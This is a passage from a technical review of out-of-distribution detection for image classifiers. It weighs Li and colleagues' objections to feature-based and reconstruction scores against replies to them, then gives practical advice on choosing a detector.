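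Li and colleagues argue that none of these methods tests whether an input comes from a different distribution. They say that an uncertain label does not mean the input is unfamiliar, and that feature distances only show whether the features are unusual. In one experiment, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, so the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. In another, logit scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating new objects from ImageNet pictures that show several objects, which are valid inputs but make the classifier uncertain.

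They also trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs to estimate how well any feature-based detector could do. Even with features from a very large model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 for new objects similar to ImageNet's. A non-linear classifier might separate the features better, so calling the remaining error irreducible, as they do, is a little too strong. Real detectors did worse still because they have no information about which features matter. Choosing the relevant directions using unfamiliar examples raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others.

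This part of the objection doesn't apply to a separate denoising autoencoder trained on pixels, which has to restore the whole image and so can't ignore all the features that distinguish cats and dogs from trucks. It applies partly to Spigler's encoder, which is shared with the classifier, and fully to an autoencoder that reconstructs a classifier's features.

Li and colleagues' second objection is to generative models and, unlike their first, applies to reconstruction scores. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q$ is the density of unfamiliar inputs and $p$ is the density of familiar ones. A model of $p$ alone leaves out $q$. In their example, familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best detector flags large values of $x$.

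An ideal denoiser's residual here is proportional to the distance from 0, so it flags large negative values too. Its AUROC is 0.855, exactly the same as the density's, while the best detector's is 0.921. Li and colleagues also found that the denoising loss of a large diffusion model could fail badly on images. This fits the explanation by Javid and colleagues that some unfamiliar images are easier to denoise.

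However, choosing the best detector in this example requires knowing where the unfamiliar data lie. If their mean were −2 instead, the same rule would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the residual would still have 0.855. Without knowledge of $q$, flagging inputs in both directions makes more sense.

Järve and colleagues make a more general version of this reply. If unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space, $q(x)$ is constant, so ranking inputs by low density gives the same order as ranking them by the ideal ratio, and therefore achieves the highest possible AUROC. The assumption of an even spread is weak, because inputs spread evenly over all possible pixel values would nearly all look like static, and inputs spread evenly over feature space would not be evenly spread over pixels.

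Wang and Xiao prove a related limit on improving a detector. If a new score reverses the order of even one pair of inputs, it does worse than the old one for some choice of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. So no detector can be best for every kind of unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from an unfamiliar distribution, but that also requires an assumption about what that distribution contains. Their objection is best taken as a reason to state and test that assumption, and it applies more strongly to claims of general detection than to a detector built for a known risk.

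### Choosing a detector

Without class labels, a user can't train the classifier that softmax and energy scores depend on. If a pretrained model produces good features for the data, nearest-neighbour distance is the simplest option because it needs only a store of familiar examples. A denoising autoencoder makes more sense for data that no such model covers, such as readings from an unusual sensor, or when low-level changes in the input matter.

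A feature distance is also a better starting point than an energy score when the features come from a large pretrained model, given how badly energy and Scale did on Swin-B. An autoencoder on those features may help, but it was barely better than a Mahalanobis distance in the medical tests by Di Salvo and colleagues.

If far-OOD inputs are the main concern and a conventional ImageNet classifier is already in place, Scale or CTM should catch most of them with little extra computation. Reconstruction error from a separate autoencoder could serve as a second check, because it doesn't depend on the classifier's features. Tests should then include blank, blurred and low-contrast images, because these are far from the training data but easy to reconstruct.
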